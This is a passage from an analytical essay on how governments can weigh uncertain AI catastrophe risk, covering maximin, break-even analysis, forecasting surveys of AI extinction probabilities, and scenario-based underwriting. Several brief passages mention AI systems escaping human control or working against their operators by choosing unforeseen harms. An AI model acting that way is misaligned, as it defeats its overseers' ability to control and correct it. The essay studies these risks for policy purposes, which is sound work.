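An official who follows maximin ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein quotes, gives an example. Someone who chooses A will either receive $100 or be shot, and someone who chooses B will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B because its worst outcome is only a slap on the wrist. If the chance of being shot were known to be 1 in 10 million, A might be the better choice, so the rule is attractive mainly when the odds are unknown.

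Gardiner took his conditions for using maximin from the political philosopher John Rawls, who relied on the rule in his theory of justice but thought it suitable only when three conditions hold. The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, she cares little about what she could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the options she rejects have outcomes that she could hardly accept. When all three hold, Gardiner thinks, governments should take precautions against the worst case.

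He applies this to climate change because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities and the damage could be catastrophic. He describes the cost of stabilizing emissions as large but manageable for the world economy. He thinks there is a reasonable case for applying it to genetically modified crops too. The social theorist Jon Elster argued for applying maximin to nuclear power, provided that the alternatives had equally good best outcomes. Sunstein accepts much of the logic but says the crops and nuclear examples now look badly out of date, which he takes as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies.

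Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise people could invoke maximin against anything they can imagine. Sunstein finds this puzzling, because dismissing an outcome as unrealistic is already a judgement about its probability. Availability bias could influence that judgement, for example by making the AI catastrophes shown in films seem the most realistic.

Whether AI meets Gardiner's conditions depends on the proposal. The $2 billion testing rule would cost less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of US GDP. If the tests were quick, the country would lose little by requiring them, so the condition that we care little about the gains would roughly hold. It doesn't hold for a ban on advanced AI. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

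### Sunstein's objections to maximin

If Gardiner's conditions hold fully, maximin may be right but is hardly necessary, since anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. Sunstein says that the measures people actually argue about have serious drawbacks. A government that followed maximin on climate change would immediately spend enormous sums, which he thinks would raise energy prices and cause unemployment and poverty. One that followed it on pandemics might keep people at home indefinitely. In the abstract of his essay, Sunstein also warns against losing potential "miracles", and he wants regulators to consider the best cases as well as the worst.

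Economists have objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would use maximin. They point out that a maximin chooser might reject an almost certain fortune with a tiny chance of disaster in favour of an option that will probably turn out very badly. Sunstein thinks this objection fails under pure uncertainty because it assumes that the odds are known, but he grants that it could work under bounded uncertainty. If regulators know that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, unqualified maximin could still require them to eliminate the risk at great expense. Someone confident that the risk from AI is in a range like that has good reason to reject maximin.

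Precautions can also create uncertain risks of their own, which is a serious difficulty for applying maximin to AI. Suppose one country halts development and a less careful rival continues. Extinction is then the worst outcome of both halting and going ahead, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. The same is true if advanced AI might have stopped an engineered pandemic. Supporters of a halt can argue that it makes extinction less likely, but then they are comparing probabilities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

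Finally, there may be too many worst cases. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, and less terrible hazards with known probabilities of up to 90 per cent. If the society spends its budget on eliminating the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for hazards that are almost certain to strike. Wiener's list of uncommon risks, from asteroids to black holes, suggests that it would not be hard to find enough catastrophes to use up the budget.

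### Weighing outcomes without probabilities

Sunstein's alternative is a rough cost-benefit analysis of whether to follow maximin. An official asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what she would lose by avoiding it. He imagines one option with a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another with a best outcome of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin favours the first. The official can sensibly choose the second if 15 is much better than 10 and the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters, but maximin is much more attractive if that difference is a matter of life and death.

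In the policy version, a technology will either bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. An official who followed maximin would ban it to avoid the small loss. Sunstein would consider allowing it, and says that such cases may favour maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome. To weigh options this way, an official needs to know roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, not only which is worse. Sunstein thinks regulators can usually estimate this, though comparing deaths in a pandemic with the cost of controlling it may be difficult.

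Although Sunstein presents this as a way to decide without probabilities, it seems to rely on them. In the technology example, a ban is better on average only if the chance of the loss is above 99.5 per cent ($2 billion ÷ $2.01 billion). Most people would allow the technology because they find such a high chance hard to believe, so they are doing a break-even analysis with a threshold that is easy to judge.

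The threshold is much harder to judge when the possible loss is extinction. Many imaginable disasters have a chance below 1 in 330,000, so an official can't assume that a particular one is more likely than that, or that a $10 billion programme would reduce its chance by that much. Extinction is vastly worse than losing $10 billion, but that doesn't show that the programme would prevent it.

Sunstein finds some indirect support for a compromise in experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer on how people want to distribute goods and services. Most participants rejected both Rawls's principle, which favours the worst-off, and the highest possible average, choosing instead the highest average provided nobody fell below a decent minimum. Sunstein thinks a sensible society would treat precautions similarly, spending to avoid especially bad outcomes without following maximin everywhere.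 For AI, this leaves open how much protection is enough, which is what governments disagree about.

He accepts that no simple rule works in the hardest cases and that someone has to make a judgement. But he ends by defending strong protective measures when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting would be imprudent, and he counts AI among such cases. He writes that these measures would help people sleep better at night, and says "so be it" if society takes too many precautions.

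This conclusion is surprising from Sunstein, who has spent much of his career warning about excessive precautions. Peace of mind is a real benefit, but a ban on a harmless chemical could provide it too. He could answer that analysts know the chemical's risk is tiny, while the risk from AI is unknown. His conclusion then depends heavily on which hazards count as uncertain, and frightened people may be quick to say that nobody knows the odds.

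### Whether break-even analysis corrects the biases

Break-even analysis does correct scope insensitivity, because the larger the loss, the smaller the reduction in probability needed to justify a given cost, in inverse proportion. It also requires officials to consider the cost, which they might forget when frightened. And it can expose disagreements. Two officials who both support the $10 billion programme may find that one expects it to lower the risk by 5 percentage points and the other by 0.1.

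Break-even analysis does much less about availability bias. The official has to judge whether the required fall in probability is plausible, and she may judge by how easily she can picture a catastrophe and a researcher preventing it. After the Hugging Face break-in, a fall of 0.1 points might have seemed much more plausible to her than it did a month earlier. The break-in was some evidence about the danger, but almost none about what $10 billion of research would achieve.

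Break-even analysis is also open to probability neglect. An official with as little feel for small numbers as the people in Kunreuther's insurance study might find a fall of 0.1 points and a fall of 0.001 points equally plausible, though the second is a hundred times smaller. Researchers could test this by giving officials the same programme with different break-even figures. If officials were responding to the figure, many more should accept the smaller one.

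Officials who exaggerate small probabilities, as Lichtenstein's subjects did with the rarest causes of death, may approve too many programmes because they will tend to think that a very low threshold has been met. Others may make the opposite mistake, as the students in Hertwig's clicking experiment did, and dismiss a catastrophe because they have never seen anything like it. Sunstein says he is sceptical of intuitive judgement under uncertainty, for reasons like those Keynes gave, but an official using break-even analysis on AI catastrophe has little else to use in judging whether the threshold is met.

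It might help if officials had to write down how much they expected a programme to lower the risk before they saw the break-even figure. Those who already favoured the programme then couldn't just agree to whatever reduction the calculation required. They could also judge several programmes side by side, which made the officials in Toma and Bell's experiment more sensitive to impact.

Officials can also compare programmes that address the same danger without knowing how likely that danger is. Suppose an official thinks that outside testing would remove 4 per cent of the risk of AI catastrophe and that a research programme of the same cost would remove 2 per cent. Those estimates could be wrong, but if they are right, testing is the better choice whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, because the unknown probability affects both programmes equally. She would need to know the size of the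 risk to decide whether either programme is a better use of the money than road barriers.

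## Whether estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe can be trusted

An official deciding whether to spend money on AI safety or road barriers needs some idea of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Researchers have tried to estimate this by asking AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public. People who calculate expected values treat the answers as rough but usable, while those who would decide without probabilities doubt that the answers measure anything.

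### How researchers collect the estimates

The most elaborate attempt to estimate this probability was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They explained their forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so on long-term questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

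According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The AI experts also disagreed with each other, with a quarter putting the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25 per cent or less and another quarter at 12 per cent or more.

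In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran a larger but simpler survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, with separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

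| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or permanent and severe loss of human power, from AI (no date) | 5 per cent |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3 per cent |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38 per cent |
| Experts, 2026 panel, slow progress | AI kills over 10 per cent of people, by 2100 | 2 per cent |
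| Experts, 2026 panel, rapid progress | AI kills over 10 per cent of people, by 2100 | 10 per cent |

These figures don't show whether experts became more worried between 2022 and 2026, because the surveys asked different people about different events. The 2026 answers came in between 19 May and 10 June, a month before the Hugging Face break-in.

The tournament participants barely changed their minds, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* puts the gap between the two sides' estimates of the probability of catastrophe at roughly 20 percentage points. The participants looked for questions that would soon be settled and might narrow the gap, but they expected the answers to close only about 1 point of it. They were much closer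 about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would do severe harm such as a major fall in population or very low well-being. So part of the dispute is about timing, which makes a large difference to any calculation that discounts future losses.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so their records so far don't show which group deserves more trust. Both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both also underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than they did but little evidence about whether such AI would kill people.

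### How wording and selection move the answers

When the institute asked the public for the probability of human extinction, the median answer was 5 per cent with one phrasing of the question and 1 in 15 million with another, a 750,000-fold difference. The likely cause is anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. An official who used the public's answers could justify almost any budget by choosing the phrasing.

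AI researchers are also suggestible, though less so. AI Impacts asked a random part of its sample for the chance that "human inability to control" advanced AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster. The median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for AI causing such a disaster in any way. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome more believable.

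Researchers can also misread the answers they get. In one question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, and initially reported the answers as forecasts of the progress itself. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 25 per cent for rapid progress. The institute revised its report after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

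Estimates also depend on who gives them. Of the specialists in the 2022 tournament, 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. On Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts and build up a score, forecasters have little incentive to estimate extinction risk accurately, because nobody would be left to receive points if extinction occurred. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reports one forecaster's suspicion that a single comment had changed the site's estimates by about 10 per cent.

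### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not use estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. They consider the ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic and think each fails for AI.

Car insurers can estimate the probability of a crash by counting similar past events, but nobody has found a set of events similar enough to extinction by AI. People have suggested the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build an AI system that escapes human control. Extrapolating from small disasters to large ones doesn't help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths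 to establish a trend, and that a trend would describe today's systems, while people fear future ones.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones should occur. The nearest equivalent for AI is to compare the computing power of machines with that of the brain. That comparison might help predict when powerful AI will arrive, but it is much less reliable than the asteroid model and doesn't address the risk of losing control of it.

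The remaining option is to trust people who have forecast well before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. They calculate that, under a common logarithmic scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the two could be told apart with confidence.

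That number is so high partly because they suppose that the two people forecast different events, so luck in the choice of events can hide the difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, about 100,000 are enough under the same rule, or about 1,100 if every event has a true probability below 1 per cent. Detecting a forecaster who says 1 per cent when the truth is 1 in a million takes even fewer. By the doctors' rule described earlier, 300 comparable cases in which nothing happens are enough to reject 1 per cent. A record can therefore reveal exaggeration of rare events, but the real strength of their argument is that nobody has 300 comparable cases for AI extinction.

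They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. Besides the self-selection among experts mentioned earlier, a high estimate can signal that someone belongs to the AI safety community. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to someone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to lean towards the high end of her range.

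The scoring argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk is 1 in a million and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 10. Her average is about 1 per cent, although she thinks the risk is probably far smaller. The scoring rule rewards reporting this average, which is also the correct number for calculating an expected loss. But nearly all of it comes from the 1 in 10 estimate, which she considers unlikely and may have little evidence for.

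Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that a government should be able to justify its restrictions to the people it restricts. If it forbids companies to release AI models openly, it should be able to give those companies better reasons than a forecaster's hunch. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also find forecasts of nearer developments useful, such as how AI will affect jobs, because events can prove those forecasts wrong.

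A reader's comment on their essay raises a different problem. The surveys don't give an analyst a baseline estimate of the risk without new policies. A respondent who answers 5 per cent has already taken into account whatever safety work and regulation they expect, and respondents may expect very different amounts. It isn't even clear what AI development without safety work would look like, since companies need their systems to be controllable in order to sell them.

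### Whether every decision implies a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that this claim is itself a forecast, and asked how much the danger would increase. She thinks everyone who takes a position on AI has a rough model of what will happen, and that numbers make those models easier to compare than words like "negligible" do.

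Stating probabilities as numbers, rather than in words like "very unlikely", also makes it possible to check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of an AI disaster at 1 in a million, and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1 per cent. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the chance of disaster to 1 in 1,000. Those beliefs are inconsistent, because the probability of the attack and the disaster both happening is already 1 per cent × 0.1 per cent, or 1 in 100,000. The sceptic has to either make the initial estimate at least ten times higher or raise it less after an attack.

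Some economists go further and say that any choice reveals a probability. Sunstein answered that a choice shows how someone bets, not what the odds are. He supports this with an example from Jon Elster. Someone could press a political scientist into giving a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on that number.

The Norwegian example is easy because no decision today depends on the answer. An official considering an AI safety proposal has to either fund it or not, but her choice reveals only which side of the break-even point her estimate is on. The $10 billion programme described earlier breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If she turns it down, she might expect it to lower the probability by 0.09 points or not at all. She can't avoid making a judgement, but that doesn't mean she should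 take it from a survey.

If she ignores the surveys, she must rely on her own impression, which is open to influence from the same films and headlines as everyone else's. The tournament's results on 38 questions give her some reason to prefer the forecasters on near-term matters, where they beat the educated public, but she has no such evidence on catastrophe. It may be sensible to use the surveys to check whether a measure passes a cost-benefit test at 0.4 per cent as well as at 10 per cent, and to treat it as doubtful if it passes only at the top of the range.

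### Writing a scenario and pricing it separately

Political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three co-authors argue in *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) that the surveys skip a step, because people can't assign sensible probabilities to AI disasters until somebody has described those disasters in detail. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who uses only the historical record sees the first group and treats the others as impossible. Carpenter and his co-authors want people to imagine events in the third group before those events happen.

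Their model is a questionnaire that the US Treasury sends to insurers under the federal terrorism insurance programme. One version describes a car bomb containing radioactive caesium and 100 pounds of TNT that explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It gives the wind speed and lists the neighbourhoods under the cloud. Insurers then estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, although no such attack has ever taken place.

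Carpenter and colleagues want a permanent version of this for AI. An agency would write a scenario, such as a terrorist using an AI model to design a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters, who set prices for insurers, would estimate its probability and cost. The agency would combine these estimates with losses from real events, publish the result and start on the next scenario.

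The people who write a disaster scenario must be separate from the underwriters who estimate its probability, because someone who has spent months inventing a disaster will find it hard to say that it will almost certainly never happen. Underwriters who had no part in writing the scenario can read it sceptically and give it a very low probability. Carpenter and colleagues expect this separation to restrain panic as well as reduce neglect.

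However, the Treasury's questionnaire is a precedent for only half of the plan, because the Treasury asks insurers how much an attack would cost them but not how likely one is. For AI catastrophe, the size of the loss is easier to estimate than the probability, and as the earlier calculations showed, the result depends much more on the probability.

The mathematics of the proposal is fairly simple. The expected yearly loss from a type of disaster is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. An analyst who doesn't use scenarios notices each imagined disaster only with some probability *π*, so on average she misses:

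(1 − *π*) × frequency × average cost

Suppose the underwriters estimate that a $10 trillion disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, which is an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If *π* is 0.3, the analyst without scenarios counts $300 million of that and misses $700 million. Carpenter and colleagues show that this shortfall adds up across kinds of disaster, and that it shrinks if the analyst gradually learns to imagine disasters without help.

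These results depend on the model's assumption that errors in the underwriters' loss figures are random and average zero. The model also measures the other analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not against the truth. If the underwriters instead overstate the frequency tenfold, so that the true expected loss is $100 million, they are wrong by $900 million and the analyst who used no scenarios is wrong by only $200 million. Carpenter and colleagues accept that anxious underwriters could trigger a needless ban. But they also write that even biased scenario-writing improves risk estimates as long as it produces new scenarios, and this example shows that it may not.

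The model also assumes that disasters occur independently, although one successful attack can encourage others. Carpenter and colleagues also note that an AI system working against its operators might choose harms nobody has written about, so some scenarios may have to stay secret.

A scenario can be useful even if its estimated probability is badly wrong. In the subway story, the attacker needs chemicals and a laboratory, so the authorities could watch for a suspicious request to the AI model and then check laboratory supplies. They can identify these precautions without knowing how often such attacks will happen.

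### When imagining a disaster makes it seem likelier

Carpenter and colleagues concede that writers may invent the kinds of disaster that come most easily to mind. The scenarios can also bias their readers, because imagining an event can make it seem more likely even when people have learned nothing new about it. The psychologist John Carroll, in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning it. Each group then thought the victory it had imagined was more likely than the other group did. Carroll found the same kind of effect when people imagined a college football team having a good or a bad season.

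Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained a related effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A as against B is:

support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Listing the parts of A usually increases its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid. Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the share of American deaths due to various causes. The table shows the average estimate for a broad category and the total when students judged its parts separately.

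| Category | Judged as a whole | Total of the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes (heart disease, cancer, other) | 58 per cent | 73 per cent |
| Unnatural causes (accident, homicide, other) | 32 per cent | 53 per cent |

About nine in ten deaths are natural, so listing specific causes made the students' estimates more accurate for natural deaths and less accurate for unnatural ones. Similarly, detailed scenarios may correct people's estimates of AI catastrophe if they underestimate it, but will probably make those estimates worse if they already overestimate it. The scenarios were supposed to help find out which of these is true.

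In this experiment, listing the parts raised the total by a factor of between 1.3 and 1.7. That is small compared with the disagreement among the tournament's forecasters, so a single round of scenarios might not distort an estimate much, but repeated rounds could distort it far more. If underwriters are reluctant to assign a probability below 1 in 1,000 to any scenario they have taken seriously, then 50 scenarios add up to about 5 per cent, even if the same underwriters would have put the probability of all AI catastrophes together at 1 per cent. Lichtenstein's subjects similarly overestimated the rarest causes of death.

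Separating writers from underwriters doesn't prevent this. It protects the underwriters from the author's attachment to the story, but they still have to read it, which is roughly what Carroll asked his subjects to do. Carpenter and colleagues want detailed stories because detail helps underwriters estimate the damage. But detail also makes a story easier to picture, so it seems more likely, even though each added particular makes that exact story less probable.

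Underwriters could guard against this by estimating the probability of AI catastrophe as a whole before reading any scenarios, then explaining any later total that exceeds that estimate. They could also read versions in which someone stops the attack, since Carroll's subjects raised or lowered their estimates depending on what they imagined. Financial pressure might help with smaller disasters, because insurers lose customers if they charge too much and lose money if they charge too little. No insurer would be around to pay out after human extinction, so the price of covering the worst cases would reflect only the underwriter's opinion.

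### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Whether smaller AI disasters occur could show whose probabilities to trust. In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62 per cent, the median superforecaster at 70 per cent and the median member of the public at 35 per cent. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one in four chance of coming by 2031. For the experts, that implies roughly a 15 per cent chance of such an event by 2031.

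One such event wouldn't settle much. If it happens by 2031, that favours a forecast of 15 per cent over one of 5 per cent by three to one, but if it doesn't, that favours the lower forecast by only 95 to 85. Researchers would learn more from hundreds of questions about common and less serious harms, such as how many AI accidents will cost more than $1 million in a year. They should then check whether forecasters who do well on these also do well on harms ten and a hundred times larger. If skill carries over at each step, there is more reason to trust the same forecasters about catastrophe, although extending the result that far would still be a guess. If skill disappears as the harms get larger, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about estimates of catastrophe.

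The proposal in *Dark Speculation* is easier to test. Researchers could choose types of AI incidents whose frequency they will know within a year or two, and randomly assign underwriters to read a one-line description, a full scenario, or a full scenario in which the incident is prevented. If the full scenarios bring estimates closer to the actual frequency, they are correcting neglect. If they push estimates well above it, separating the underwriters from the scenario writers is not enough protection.
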